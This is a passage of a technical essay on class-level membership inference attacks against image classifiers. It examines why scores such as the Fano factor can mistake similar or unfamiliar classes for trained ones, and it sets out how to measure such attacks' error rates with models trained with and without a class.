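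The actual separation may have been much better than this. "At most 0.001" is also consistent with every trained class outscoring every untrained one, and the paper's description of the result as "clearly distinguishable" suggests something like that. But even complete separation of these twenty classes would not establish the attack's error rate on a new class.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, explain what measuring such an error rate would require. They consider someone who wants to prove to a judge that a company used their data to train a model. The data can be one image or a whole collection. The relevant false positive rate is the chance that the test comes out positive for a model trained without that data. To measure it, one keeps the data fixed, trains the model many times without it and counts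 how often the test comes out positive.

Testing a single model on other data it never trained on gives a different quantity. In an extreme case described by Zhang and colleagues, half of all models trained without a certain target still have a low loss on it, but every model has a high loss on all other unfamiliar data. A test that treats a low loss as proof of training would have an apparent false positive rate of 0 on the other data and a real one of 50% on the target. In a face recogniser, the target might be a stranger who looks very much like one of the people in the training set. The attacker could not learn how often the attack would wrongly flag this stranger by testing other strangers, however many they tried.

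Sharma and Chen repeated their experiments, which averages out some of the random variation in training, but in every run the networks were trained on the digits and not on the clothing. Zhang and colleagues think the proper measurement is impossible for large commercial models, since outsiders do not know the full training set and could not afford to retrain them. Neither obstacle applies to a small digit classifier, so the 2019 experiment could have included networks trained without one of the digits.

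### Digits against clothing

The network trained on the digits and not on the clothing, but the two sets of images also look different. Digits are thin pen strokes on an empty background, while shirts and bags fill much of the picture. If the digits get higher scores, the reason may be that the network learned those ten classes, or only that the clothing comes from a different collection and looks unlike the training data.

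Researchers who study membership inference have run into the same problem. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper, proposes checking for it by trying to separate members from non-members without using the model. If the two groups come from the same source, this "blind" attack should do no better than guessing. On the test sets then used for large models, it did better, often because the non-members were newer than the members.

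A blind attack, one that never queries the network, could get all twenty answers right in the digit experiment by calling every digit "trained" and every item of clothing "untrained". Sharma and Chen's attack did use the network's answers, but their experiment cannot distinguish an attack that detects training from one that detects clothing.

Some classes may also score higher whatever the network was trained on. Handwritten 1s look much more alike than handbags do, and any network will tend to give similar pictures the same label. In *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) try to detect which data sets a model for spreadsheet-like data was trained on. To guard against measures that pick up differences unrelated to training, they split data sets the model never trained on into random halves and record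 the gap each measure finds between the halves. They keep a measure only if it finds a larger gap between the suspect data and the known data than it does in 95% of these random splits. Sharma and Chen could have looked for differences unrelated to training with their object network, which had trained on neither digits nor clothing. If the digits had outscored the clothing on that network too, training could not have explained the whole difference.

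The problem has persisted since the 2019 paper. *FiMMIA* (2025), a study of membership inference on several kinds of media, describes a check that trains a simple classifier to tell members from non-members using surface features, such as the texture of an image. Most of the recent text and image benchmarks the researchers checked had severe differences between the two groups. Only one, LAION-MI, was mostly unaffected.

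The paper reports no test of the face network on a person who was not in its training set, which is a more serious gap given the attack's purpose. Testing Sharma and Chen's own example, a recogniser trained on ten people, would have required photographs of an eleventh person taken in the same way as the rest. Their classes from outside the training set came from other collections instead.

### Twelve photographs against a thousand

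The comparison between objects and faces has another problem if the researchers used raw Fano factors, because the CIFAR-10 test set has 1000 images per class and the LFW test set has only about 12 per person. With ten labels, the highest possible Fano factor for 12 photographs is 10.8.

If the researchers used these test sets and raw label counts, the trained objects would have scored about 773 and the untrained people at most about 11. The trained classes would have scored higher even if the object network had given all of a person's photographs the same label, which is the pattern the attack treats as a sign of training. The researchers could have used all 1,550 LFW photographs, since the object network had trained on none of them, but the maximum score would still have averaged only about 116 per person.

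The opposite pairing, with objects as the untrained classes for the face network, would have put the attacker at a disadvantage. An object class with 1000 pictures would outscore a perfectly recognised person with 12 photographs once about 19% of the object pictures received the same label.

None of this applies if the researchers divided the counts by the number of images before computing the Fano factor, or if they averaged the network's confidence vectors. Either step would put all classes on the same scale, leaving small classes with only a slight advantage.

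The paper mentions both label counts and output probabilities, so more than one of these readings is possible. The instructions for the code do not resolve the ambiguity, because the scripts they describe only save the predictions, and users must calculate the entropy or Fano factor themselves. The instructions also cover only the digit network. The choice of reading matters much less for the digit experiment, since MNIST and Fashion-MNIST both have about 1000 test images per class.

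The small number of photographs would also make scores on the face network very coarse. With 12 photographs and 12 labels, a person scores 11 if the network makes no mistakes, about 9.2 after one mistake and about 7.5 after two. If accuracy is 94.3% and mistakes are independent, about 49% of people in the training set would have no mistakes, 36% would have one and 12% would have two. Nearly all of them would have one of these three scores, and a single badly lit photograph could move someone from one score to the next.

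Twelve is also only an average. Exactly twelve people in LFW have at least 50 photographs, 1,560 in total, so these are probably the people in the subset. There are 530 photographs of George W. Bush and 52 of Jacques Chirac. A proportional test set would contain about 51 photographs of Bush and five of Chirac. If the network recognised both men perfectly, Bush's raw Fano factor would be about ten times Chirac's.

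### What the experiment was for

The attack was a small part of a paper about a defence. Sharma and Chen needed pictures to which an ordinary network responds very differently, to test whether disguising the training images removed the difference. Digits and clothing are a reasonable choice for that. They were also careful about what a positive result means, and included a caveat about closely related classes.

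The design also suits one of the aims they attribute to the adversary, identifying the "domain" of the training data. Suppose a cloud provider has a classifier with ten numbered outputs and wants to know whether it classifies digits or clothing. The score would answer this question whether it responds to one missing class or to a wholly different kind of picture. Digits against clothing is therefore a realistic test for this adversary, and the result is encouraging. It is much weaker evidence about an adversary who already knows that the model recognises faces and wants to find out whether a particular person is among them.

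## Why a class the model never saw can look as if it had been trained on

Face recognisers are a hard case for class-membership attacks, because the attacker has to tell whether a particular person was in the training set or only resembles someone who was. The model may give nearly all photographs of a person it never saw the label of the person in the training set who looks most like them. The histogram of predicted labels then has one tall bar, as it would for a trained class.

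The best evidence on this comes from research on class unlearning. To check whether a model has properly unlearned a class, researchers need to know how it would behave if it had never seen that class. They find out by training a leave-one-class-out model from scratch on the same data without the class.

### Automobiles labeled as trucks

In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) trained one 18-layer ResNet on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and another on every class except automobiles. They then tested both networks on the 1000 automobile images in the test set. The first version of the paper, titled *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning*, reports the counts.

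| Predicted label | Network trained with automobiles | Network trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 976 | – |
| Truck | 18 | 889 |
| Ship | 2 | 73 |
| Airplane | 3 | 25 |
| The six animal labels together | 1 | 13 |

By the formula for the Fano factor, the automobiles score 853 out of a possible 900 on the first network and 685 out of a possible 889 on the second. The classes that the second network trained on range from 668 for cats to 849 for trucks. It labeled 880 of the 1000 cats correctly and 67 as dogs. The automobiles, which it never trained on, therefore score higher than the cats, a class it trained on. Entropy puts the two classes in the same wrong order, with 0.67 bits for the automobiles and 0.79 for the cats.

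The other eight trained classes all score above 725. A cut-off of 700 would get nine of the ten classes right, missing only the cats, but an attacker could choose that cut-off only after learning which classes were in the training set.

Training adjusts the weights only to separate the classes that are present. A network trained without cars can presumably tell trucks from ships and animals by their wheels and windscreens. Cars have these too, and training never penalized the network for labeling a car as a truck. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues illustrate this with three classes, A, B and C, where B is more like A than C. A network trained on all three learns a region for B, but one trained only on A and C learns a single boundary between them, and most of B falls on A's side.

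A slightly stronger resemblance to one class can be enough for a network to choose that label far more often than the others. In the final layer, the network has a list of weights for each label, and the researchers measured how similar these lists were in the network trained on all ten classes. On a scale where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction, automobile scored 0.937 with truck, 0.922 with ship and 0.919 with airplane. Yet the network trained without automobiles labeled 12 times as many of them trucks as ships. Only the highest-scoring label counts for each picture, so a narrow lead that holds for most pictures produces a large difference in the totals.

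The researchers also looked at the networks' internal representations, the numbers that a network computes from a picture just before the final layer. In the network trained on all ten classes, the test pictures form ten separate clusters. In the one trained without automobiles, the automobiles and trucks share a cluster. In a CIFAR-100 network trained without beavers, the beavers share a cluster with the shrews.

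These plots use t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two. It mostly keeps close neighbours together but distorts larger distances, so the plots are better evidence that the classes mix than of how far apart any two clusters are. The beaver plot also shows only about ten of the hundred classes. But if the classes mix as thoroughly as they appear to, seeing full confidence vectors would not help the attacker much, because the network computes them from the same numbers that t-SNE takes as input.

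### Classes with one close neighbour and classes with several

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues repeated the test with each CIFAR-10 class left out in turn. Every time, the network assigned most pictures of the missing class to a few similar classes. The researchers attribute this to similarities in the data rather than to the network's design.

For the attack, it matters a great deal whether "a few" means one or four. The errors of the ordinary ten-class network give a rough idea of which classes have a single close neighbour:

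| Class | Errors per 1000 pictures | Most common wrong label | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 24 | Truck | 75% |
| Truck | 33 | Automobile | 64% |
| Dog | 89 | Cat | 55% |
| Cat | 121 | Dog | 53% |
| Ship | 41 | Airplane | 44% |
| Frog | 22 | Cat | 41% |
| Deer | 35 | Cat | 37% |
| Airplane | 39 | Bird and ship (tied) | 33% each |
| Bird | 78 | Deer | 29% |
| Horse | 43 | Deer and dog (tied) | 28% each |

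The attack should go wrong most often for the classes at the top. If a network trained without birds assigned bird images to the other labels in the same proportions as these errors, the bird class would have a Fano factor of about 69, far below that of any trained class.

This forecast is probably too low. For automobiles, 75% of the errors were trucks, but the network trained without automobiles labeled 89% of them as trucks. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found the same tendency when they took the ordinary network's probabilities for automobiles and for frogs, removed the correct label and scaled up the rest. The leave-one-class-out models favoured the most similar classes more strongly than these rescaled probabilities did. (The paper's unlearning method, TREW, corrects for this, and its attack, CMIA, looks for unlearned models that lack the pattern.)

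A class with several close relatives should be less of a problem. CIFAR-100 has willows and several other kinds of tree. A network made to unlearn willows labeled 25% of them as palm trees, 17% as forest and 14% as oaks, for a normalised concentration of only about 0.1. But that network had once trained on willows, and unlearning only approximates a leave-one-class-out model. In the same paper, an unlearned CIFAR-10 network labeled 70% of automobiles as trucks, compared with 89% for a leave-one-class-out model.

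The researchers did not test faces, so we can only guess how a face recogniser would distribute strangers over its labels. If it was trained on ten people, one of them may well be a clear best match for a stranger because there are few alternatives. If it was trained on thousands, it might spread the stranger's photographs over several moderately similar people, but the training set is also more likely to contain a near-double.

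Networks can confuse digits too. In the same research, for a network trained without 8s, the remaining class closest to 8 was 3. Sharma and Chen might have run into this problem in 2019 if they had left out a digit instead of bringing in images of clothing.

### Why no single cut-off works

Cats and automobiles had nearly equal scores, but the order can be much more wrong than that. Suppose an attacker has 1000 pictures of each candidate class and a model with nine labels. The model never trained on one of the classes, but gives 70% of its pictures the label of a similar class and spreads the rest evenly. It did train on the other class, but recognises it only 60% of the time and again spreads the rest evenly. The Fano factors are

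untrained class: 1000 × (9 × 0.7 − 1)² / (9 × 8) ≈ 390

trained class: 1000 × (9 × 0.6 − 1)² / (9 × 8) ≈ 269

No cut-off gets both classes right. A cut-off below 269 flags both, and one above 390 flags neither. Anywhere in between, the attack flags only the untrained class, so it gets both wrong.

Using more pictures, even 100,000 of each class, would only make the attacker surer of the wrong order, because the error does not come from chance variation. Entropy also gives the wrong order, at 1.78 bits for the untrained class and 2.17 for the trained one. When the remaining pictures are spread evenly over the other labels, both measures rank the classes only by the share of pictures given the most common label. The attack then puts two classes in the wrong order whenever the untrained class's most common label gets a larger share than the trained class's correct label.

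Models with many similar labels often reach about 60% accuracy on classes they were trained on. A CIFAR-100 network in *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* correctly classified 60% of otter images and 58% of boy images. A network trained on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, averaged about 63% accuracy across them.

Training the model better would raise the scores of the trained classes, but it might also raise those of untrained classes. A network that recognizes trucks very reliably could also label automobiles as trucks more consistently. The CIFAR-10 counts come from networks of similar accuracy, so they cannot show whether this happens.

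A separate cut-off for each class would be more promising. The automobile pictures scored 853 on the network trained on automobiles and 685 on the one that was not. An attacker who knew both scores could set a cut-off between them that worked for automobiles, although it would be wrong for cats.

### Pictures unlike anything in the training set

A network trained on trucks has an obvious label for automobiles, but none for X-rays or pages of handwriting. Such pictures may scatter over all the labels, as an attacker might hope, or they may all get the same one.

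Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied how a network's outputs change as its inputs become less like the training data. They tested networks on rotated digits, noisy pictures of automobiles and, for networks trained on ImageNet photographs, sketches of the same objects. To measure how unfamiliar a set of inputs was, they trained a small separate model to distinguish those inputs from the training data. The more easily it could do so, the closer the classifier's outputs were, on average, to one constant confidence vector. This vector roughly matched the label frequencies in the training set, which are the best prediction a network can make without using the picture.

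Each layer of a network multiplies its input by weights and then adds fixed numbers called biases. Kang and colleagues found that the numbers computed from unfamiliar pictures fit the weights poorly, so the signal from the picture weakens in the later layers and the biases account for more and more of the output. They calculated that if the signal near the end were zero, the network's output would be close to the label frequencies. They also proved, for a simplified kind of deep network, that the signal persists only if it lies along one narrow direction in each layer.

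They measured probabilities rather than winning labels, so the consequences for the attack are an inference. CIFAR-10 has the same number of training pictures in each class, so the constant is close to 10% for every label. Suppose it is 10.4% for frog and slightly under 10% for each of the others. If the remaining signal from each picture is too weak to overturn that lead, the classifier labels every picture a frog and the normalised concentration is 1. If the signal is a little stronger, it determines the label, and the labels may scatter. The same drift towards a constant can produce either a very high score or a very low one.

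Unequal class sizes make it more likely that a network will give every image of an unseen class the same label. George W. Bush probably accounts for about a third of the photographs in the LFW subset, so for a network trained on them in the same proportions, the constant output would give Bush a probability of about 34%. If the network's outputs for pictures of handbags were close enough to that constant, it would label them all as Bush, and an attacker who saw only the labels could conclude that it had trained on handbags.

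Confidence vectors would help more here than with automobiles and trucks, because averaging them would show that the top label has only a narrow lead. An attacker who sees only labels could submit several kinds of unrelated pictures. If they all get the same label as the candidate class, the attacker could distrust a tall bar in the histogram of predicted labels.

Kang and colleagues do not claim that the drift always occurs. It did not occur with adversarial pictures, which are deliberately altered to fool a network, and they cannot yet say when it will occur or how far it will go. Clothing is also not random noise to a digit network. The clothing in Sharma and Chen's experiment could have scattered, collapsed or done something in between, depending on the garment.

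A developer can let a network abstain instead of choosing a label. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible answer, with 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Guessing blindly among ten labels earns −3.5 points on average, so the constant for these networks favours abstaining, and they abstained more often as the pictures became less familiar. Standard classifiers given the same option almost never abstained. A model trained to abstain would probably do so on unrelated pictures, and an attacker who knew which output meant "abstain" could ignore it. But a model trained on trucks might still label automobiles as trucks, because they are much closer to its training data.

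### When the labels are narrower than the question

The attack can miss a category that is broader than the model's labels, like the "vehicles" that split between cars and trucks, even if that category makes up the whole training set. Suppose a classifier has 100 labels, each a breed of dog, and never makes a mistake. An attacker who wants to know whether it trained on dogs submits 1000 pictures, ten of each breed. Every label gets ten pictures, so the Fano factor is 0. Labels assigned at random would give an average Fano factor of 0.99, so the attack would find less evidence of training on dogs in the perfect classifier than in random labels.

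More generally, if a category covers m of a model's k labels equally and the model makes no mistakes, the normalised concentration is

C = (1/m − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

When k is large, this is close to 1/m. If the 100 breeds are among a model's 1000 labels, C is about 0.009. The Fano factor is 9, well above the random average of 1 but far below the maximum of 999. The attacker might notice that 900 of the labels never appeared, which would show that the model treats dogs differently from many other things. But images from an untrained category could also receive only a limited set of labels.

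Testing one breed at a time solves the problem. A category narrower than the label still produces a tall bar, so an attacker who doesn't know how finely the owner divided the labels should choose a narrow category. Face recognisers largely avoid the problem because the attacker asks about one person and the model has one label per person.

### When the label is wider than the question

When the candidate class is narrow, a tall bar may come from a wider label, as with the beagles and the dog label. The model could have learned the wider label with or without pictures of the candidate class.

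Two of the image collections that Kang and colleagues used come from a benchmark called BREEDS, where the labels are broad categories and the test pictures show subtypes missing from the training set. These collections followed the general pattern, with outputs closer to the constant for less familiar pictures. A missing breed might therefore produce slightly less confident predictions than one that was included. To detect this, the attacker would need the confidence vectors and knowledge of how confident the model normally is about that breed.

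The same ambiguity can affect a system for recognising people if its labels are groups, such as an access-control model that sorts faces into "staff" and "visitor". If all of someone's photographs are labelled "staff", that person may have been in the training set, or the model may have extended the label to a new face. With only two labels, a tall bar is also much less surprising.

### What a high score establishes

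A high score means the model consistently gives pictures of the candidate class the same output. The model may have trained on the class, either under its own label or as part of a wider one. But it may instead have trained on something similar, or it may assign unfamiliar pictures to a single label.

An attacker can sometimes check whether a similar class explains the result by testing that class too. The CIFAR-10 network trained on both automobiles and trucks gave 976 automobiles one label and 967 trucks another. The network trained without automobiles gave 889 automobiles and 980 trucks the same label. Even if the labels were numbers rather than names, an attacker who tested both classes would see that they shared a label and that more trucks than automobiles received it. The most likely explanation would be that the model had trained on trucks but not automobiles, although a broad "vehicle"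 label containing mostly trucks could produce similar results.

If the candidate class is no broader than the model's labels, a low score is often more informative than a high one. Suppose 95% of trained classes and 40% of untrained classes score above the cut-off, and the attacker initially gives the class a 50% chance of being in the training set. A high score then raises the probability to 70%, while a low score reduces it to about 8%. The 40% is invented, and the real figure depends on how many untrained candidates have a close neighbour among the trained classes. But any attack that often mistakes similar classes for trained ones will have this imbalance.

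Comparing rival classes works for automobiles because trucks are an obvious rival. In a secret face recogniser, the rival to a person the model never saw is whoever in the training set looks most like them, and the attacker usually doesn't know who that is.

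## How to test the attack on a trained classifier

To measure the attack's error rate, a tester needs some models trained with a class and some trained without it, and must query both with the same pictures of that class. Anyone who can train a small network can do this with a public data set such as CIFAR-10. Sharma and Chen took the classes their model had not trained on from other image collections, and the automobile and truck counts come from a single pair of networks, so neither result gives an error rate.

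### Training with and without each class

The tester first trains five networks on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. They differ only in the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training images. Then, for each class, the tester trains five networks on the other nine classes, which brings the total to 55 training runs.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues left out each class in turn, with three random seeds, and their settings are a reasonable starting point. They trained each ResNet-18 for 101 to 201 passes through the data, in batches of 128 images, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold every 40 passes. The networks correctly labeled about 95% of new images from the classes they had trained on, whether or not a class was missing, so a difference in scores is unlikely to come from a difference in overall accuracy.

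The five full networks and the five without automobiles then label the same 1000 automobile pictures from the test set. This gives five "present" cases and five "absent" cases. Repeating the test for all ten classes gives 50 of each.

The pictures are identical in both groups, so a rule that uses only the pictures gives the same answer for a present case and its absent partner. Its true positive rate therefore equals its false positive rate, which is no better than guessing. This removes the digits-against-clothing problem and the problem that some classes, such as handwritten 1s, look more uniform than others. The absent cases can also be used to measure the kind of false positive rate that Zhang and colleagues ask for.

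The full networks still differ from the others in having ten labels instead of nine, so the tester should compare normalised concentrations instead of raw Fano factors. Automobile images score 0.95 on the network that trained on them and 0.77 on the one that did not.

The tester can also swap in a replacement class, which keeps the number of labels at ten. The replacement should not resemble the missing class. If pickup trucks replaced automobiles, for example, the network would label many automobile pictures as pickup trucks. Another option, which needs no further training, is to compare two networks the tester already has, one trained without automobiles and one trained without frogs. Both have nine labels and 45,000 training pictures, but only the second trained on automobiles.

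### The steps in order

1. **Fix the class definition** before training anything. The makers of CIFAR-10 left pickup trucks out of both the automobile and the truck class, so a tester who queries the networks with pickups is testing a different class. The same definition has to govern what the tester removes. Deleting a person's portraits is not enough if the person also appears in the background of other pictures.
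2. **Use equal numbers of images** for every class and the same images for every network. None of them may be in the training set, and the tester should not use them to decide when to stop training.
3. **Compute the score**, with the small-sample correction if there are few pictures. The tester should choose between the Fano factor and entropy beforehand, because trying both and reporting the better one makes the attack look stronger than it is.
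4. **Set the threshold on reference models**, which are the networks from the other seeds.
5. **Decide**. The tester applies the threshold to the network that is playing the target, records whether the answer was right, and then gives another network the role of target.

### Why the threshold must not come from the target

A tester who looks at the target's scores can nearly always find a cut-off that makes the attack look good, but a real attacker doesn't have that option.

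Jebreel and Sánchez measured how much this matters for LiRA, the single-image attack. They trained 256 networks, used each as the target once, and set the attack's threshold to the median of the thresholds from the other 255. They aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001%. When they instead took the threshold from the target's own scores, as most earlier evaluations had done, LiRA produced no false positives. With thresholds from the reference models, the average false positive rate on CIFAR-10 networks trained with precautions against overfitting was 0.033%, 33 times the intended rate. If one candidate in a hundred was a member, about a third of LiRA's positive results were wrong.

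A separate threshold for each class is better than one for all classes, because a single threshold would get at least one of the automobiles and the cats wrong. Early membership inference attacks used one threshold for every picture, and *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes how adjusting the threshold to each picture greatly improved them. For the class attack, the tester sets each class's threshold using reference models trained with and without that class.

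Some auditors can't train on the class they are looking for. For example, Thaker, Kale and colleagues (2026) note in *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* that an auditor may not legally possess child sexual abuse material. They found that LiRA does badly when its reference models weren't trained on the class. Those models give the missing label a probability of zero, so LiRA treats any confidence the target model has in that label as a sign of membership. In tests on the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, LiRA found on average only 1.4% of the members at a false positive rate of 1%.

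The class attack should work better under this restriction, because its score doesn't depend on the correct label. Such an auditor can train only reference models without the class, but their scores on the pictures would be enough to set a threshold for false positives. Someone with legal access would still have to run the pictures through those models. The auditor could not measure how many trained classes the attack misses at that threshold.

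### Which error rates to report

The simplest analysis subtracts each class's absent score from its present score. If the average difference were positive for all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the probability of that by chance would be 1 in 1024. This would be good evidence that training on a class raises its score but, like the p-value from 2019, it wouldn't give the attack's error rate.

The main result should be the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, meaning the share of classes in the training set that the attack detects while wrongly flagging very few classes outside it.

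Researchers studying membership inference used to report averages, which can hide a very poor attack. In *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2020) reproduced an attack on a CIFAR-100 network. The attack had a precision of 87% and found 88% of the members, but it also wrongly flagged 64% of the non-members. The precision looked high because the evaluation contained five members for every non-member, so calling every picture a member would have given a precision of 83%. With five non-members for every member, the same attack had a precision of 21%.

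In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022), the paper that introduced LiRA, Carlini and colleagues argued for measuring attacks at low false positive rates. A popular alternative is the AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, but it can rank attacks in the wrong order. In one of Jebreel and Sánchez's CIFAR-10 experiments, a simple single-threshold attack had an AUC of 0.60, and a version of LiRA that needs less computation had 0.56. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the simple attack found 0.1% of the members, the same as blind guessing, while the LiRA version found 3.3%.

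The low-rate measure is now standard. Thaker and colleagues use it as their main metric, and Jebreel and colleagues describe a consensus in its favour. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls it "increasingly recommended".

The tester should also report the class attack's results separately for classes with and without a close relative in the training set. Suppose the attack wrongly flags half of the absent classes that have a close relative and none of the others. The combined false positive rate would then depend mainly on how many of the absent classes have a close relative.

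The tester has to decide which classes have a close relative before looking at the absent scores, because the relative is supposed to explain why an absent score is high. One possible rule counts a class as having a close relative if more than half of its errors on a full network go to a single label. On the CIFAR-10 network whose errors appear in the previous section, automobiles, trucks, cats and dogs meet this rule. That gives 20 absent cases with a relative and 30 without. The four classes form two pairs, so the first group's effective size is below 20.

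### How many cases are enough

With 50 absent cases, the smallest measurable false positive rate above zero is 2%. A tester who wants the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% can therefore only report it at zero observed false positives. Thaker and colleagues had the same problem with images. They measured false positives on 1000 images from each class, so a rate of 0.1% would have depended on a single image, and they called their results at that rate "not meaningful".

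Zero false positives in 50 cases doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is r and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing none in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The last column of the table shows the precision at this rate, assuming the attack finds every trained class and one in ten candidates was in the training set.

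| Independent absent cases, none flagged | Highest plausible false positive rate | Precision at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 66% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 92% |
| 511 | 0.6% | 95% |

A perfect score on 50 independent cases is thus compatible with an attack whose positive results are wrong a third of the time. And the 50 cases are not independent, because five networks without automobiles will probably all treat automobiles in much the same way. If m cases share each class and the correlation between them is ρ, then n cases are worth roughly

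n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With five seeds and a correlation of 0.8, the 50 cases are worth about 12. Even an unlimited number of seeds would be worth only 12.5.

The correlation may well be that high. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues measured how often a simple classifier, using only a network's output for the closest remaining class, mistook pictures of the missing class for the remaining one. For automobiles and trucks, the rate was 90%, with a standard deviation of about 1 point across three networks. Across all ten classes, the standard deviation was about 11 points. This rate differs from the class attack's score, but it suggests that the choice of class matters far more than the seed. The tester should therefore compute error bars by resampling whole classes, with all their seeds, instead of single cases.

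Having few classes also makes the threshold less reliable. Suppose an attacker has no reference models for the candidate class and sets the threshold just above the highest absent score among nine other classes. If the candidate is no different in kind from those nine, it is as likely as any of them to have the highest absent score of the ten. The threshold would then wrongly flag a new class up to one time in ten, even though it produced no false positives on the reference classes.

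Wahdany and colleagues use a p-value that takes this into account. For n reference cases known to be absent, it is

p = (1 + number of reference cases that score at least as high as the candidate) / (n + 1)

A test against nine classes cannot give a p-value below 1/10, and reaching 1/100 takes 99 classes. The same limit applies to a threshold for automobiles alone, so five networks trained without automobiles cannot give a p-value below 1/6. LiRA avoids the limit by fitting a normal distribution to the reference scores and extrapolating, but five scores give a very unreliable estimate of the distribution's tail.

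CIFAR-100 is therefore a better choice for a tester who cares about low false positive rates. Each network can train on a random 50 of the 100 classes, so that all networks have the same number of labels. Forty such networks would provide 2000 present and 2000 absent cases, although these too are correlated. Each class has only 100 test pictures, which makes the small-sample correction more important.

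This design also lets the tester check how closely related classes affect the scores, which the CIFAR-10 design doesn't allow. CIFAR-100 sorts its classes into 20 groups of five, such as willows and four other kinds of tree. In about 6% of the absent cases, or roughly 110 of the 2000, the other four classes in the group would also be missing from the training set. The tester could compare scores from these cases with scores for the same class when its relatives were in the training set.

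Scores from the same network can depend on each other as well. If automobiles and trucks share a label, that is evidence about both classes at once. Du and colleagues exploit similar connections between single records: they first identify the records that are almost certainly members, then train new reference models that include them. On MNIST, this increased the share of members that LiRA found at a false positive rate of 0.001% more than fivefold. (They call the method CMIA, but it has nothing to do with the class unlearning attack of the same name.)

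### What counts as the training set

Many developers take a network that somebody else has trained on a large collection of images, usually ImageNet, and train it further on their own. This further training is called fine-tuning, and the original network is called the pretrained backbone. Fine-tuning often works better than training from scratch. Jebreel and Sánchez got 97% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a pretrained network, compared with 94% for the best one they trained from scratch.

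A pretrained backbone complicates a class-membership test because its training data may include the omitted class. ImageNet, for example, includes several kinds of car. If a tester fine-tunes an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10 without automobiles, the resulting classifier has no automobile label, but its weights still reflect thousands of pictures of cars. This could raise or lower the score. The network might distinguish cars from trucks well enough to scatter the automobiles over several labels, or it might group them so tightly that they all get the same one.

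Even careful papers can be unclear about whether a model was pretrained. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues write that they used a pretrained ResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet, a data set drawn from ImageNet, and two sentences later that they trained all models from scratch. If the first statement is right and the pretraining was on ImageNet, their "retrained" Tiny-ImageNet model had already been trained on the class it was meant to exclude. This problem doesn't affect their CIFAR-10 networks, which produced the automobile counts.

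*OpenLVLM-MIA* (Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues, 2025) treats each stage of training separately. It studies models that answer questions about pictures, which are typically trained in three stages, each on different data. Popular models of this kind contain a component whose training data OpenAI never published, so the researchers built their own model from public data only. For each stage, they selected 1000 pictures that were in the training data and 1000 that were not.

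A tester of the class attack can do the same on a smaller scale, by training from scratch or by pretraining on data from which they have removed the class. If neither is practical, the tester should report that "absent" means absent from the fine-tuning data. The distinction can matter a lot for a face recogniser. A person whose photographs were only in the pretraining data has no label of their own, so the attack may well miss them, but they might still object to that use.

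### Checking whether the pictures give the answer away

Not every test can use the paired design. Someone with only one face recogniser may have to compare the people in its training set with different people outside it. Running a blind attack as a baseline then shows how much of the attack's success could come from the pictures themselves.

Miyamoto and colleagues pass each picture through DINOv2, a general-purpose network that converts pictures into lists of numbers, and train a linear classifier on those numbers to tell members from non-members. They train it on four fifths of the pictures, test it on the remaining fifth, and repeat until every fifth has been tested. On part of an older benchmark, where the non-members were newer photographs than the members, the linear classifier had an AUC of 0.95 without any access to the target model. On the researchers' own benchmark, the AUC was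 between 0.52 and 0.58.

For a class test, all pictures of one person have to stay in the same fifth. Otherwise the classifier can learn to recognise the person and repeat that person's label from its training data. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* includes a similar precaution for a test set of book extracts. The AUC of a classifier that used only the words in each extract fell from 0.91 to 0.80, still far better than chance, when no author appeared in both its training and its test data.

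The tester should score the baseline at the same low false positive rate as the attack, because groups of members and non-members that look alike on average can still contain a few members that are easy to spot. LAION-MI, a dataset of captioned images, uses non-members selected to be hard to tell from members on average. Yet at a false positive rate of 1%, a blind attack that looked for unusual words in the captions found 8.9% of the members, while the best attack with access to the model had found 2.5%.

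Wahdany and colleagues use a different baseline. They run the whole attack on a second, "blind" model that trained on none of the data in question, and count only the improvement over that result. On one target model, one version of the attack had an AUC of 0.675, but it had 0.686 on the blind model, so the first score is not evidence that the target trained on the data. For another target the figures were 0.99 and 0.69, so most of that signal came from training. A tester of image classifiers could do the same with a network that trained on neither group of people.

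### Models that nobody else can retrain

The controlled test gives error rates for networks that the tester trained. Applying those rates to a company's model means assuming that the company used similar data and a similar training method, which outsiders usually can't check.

Zhang and colleagues describe a test that requires no reference models. The data owner picks one of N equally suitable items at random, publishes it and keeps the others private. Later, the owner scores all N on the suspect model. If the model did not train on the published item, its behaviour can't depend on which item the owner picked, so the published item has at most a k/N chance of ranking among the top k.

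The same idea could work for a class. A photo agency could generate pictures of 200 artificial people, add one of these people to its catalogue at random, and later run the class attack for all 200 on a face recogniser. If the recogniser was not trained on the published person's pictures, the chance of that person getting the highest score would be at most 1 in 200. This holds even if one of the artificial people closely resembles somebody in the training set, because the agency chose whom to publish at random. The method only protects pictures that the owner prepared in advance, so it can't help someone whose photographs are already online.

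## Telling whether a deleted class was once in the training set

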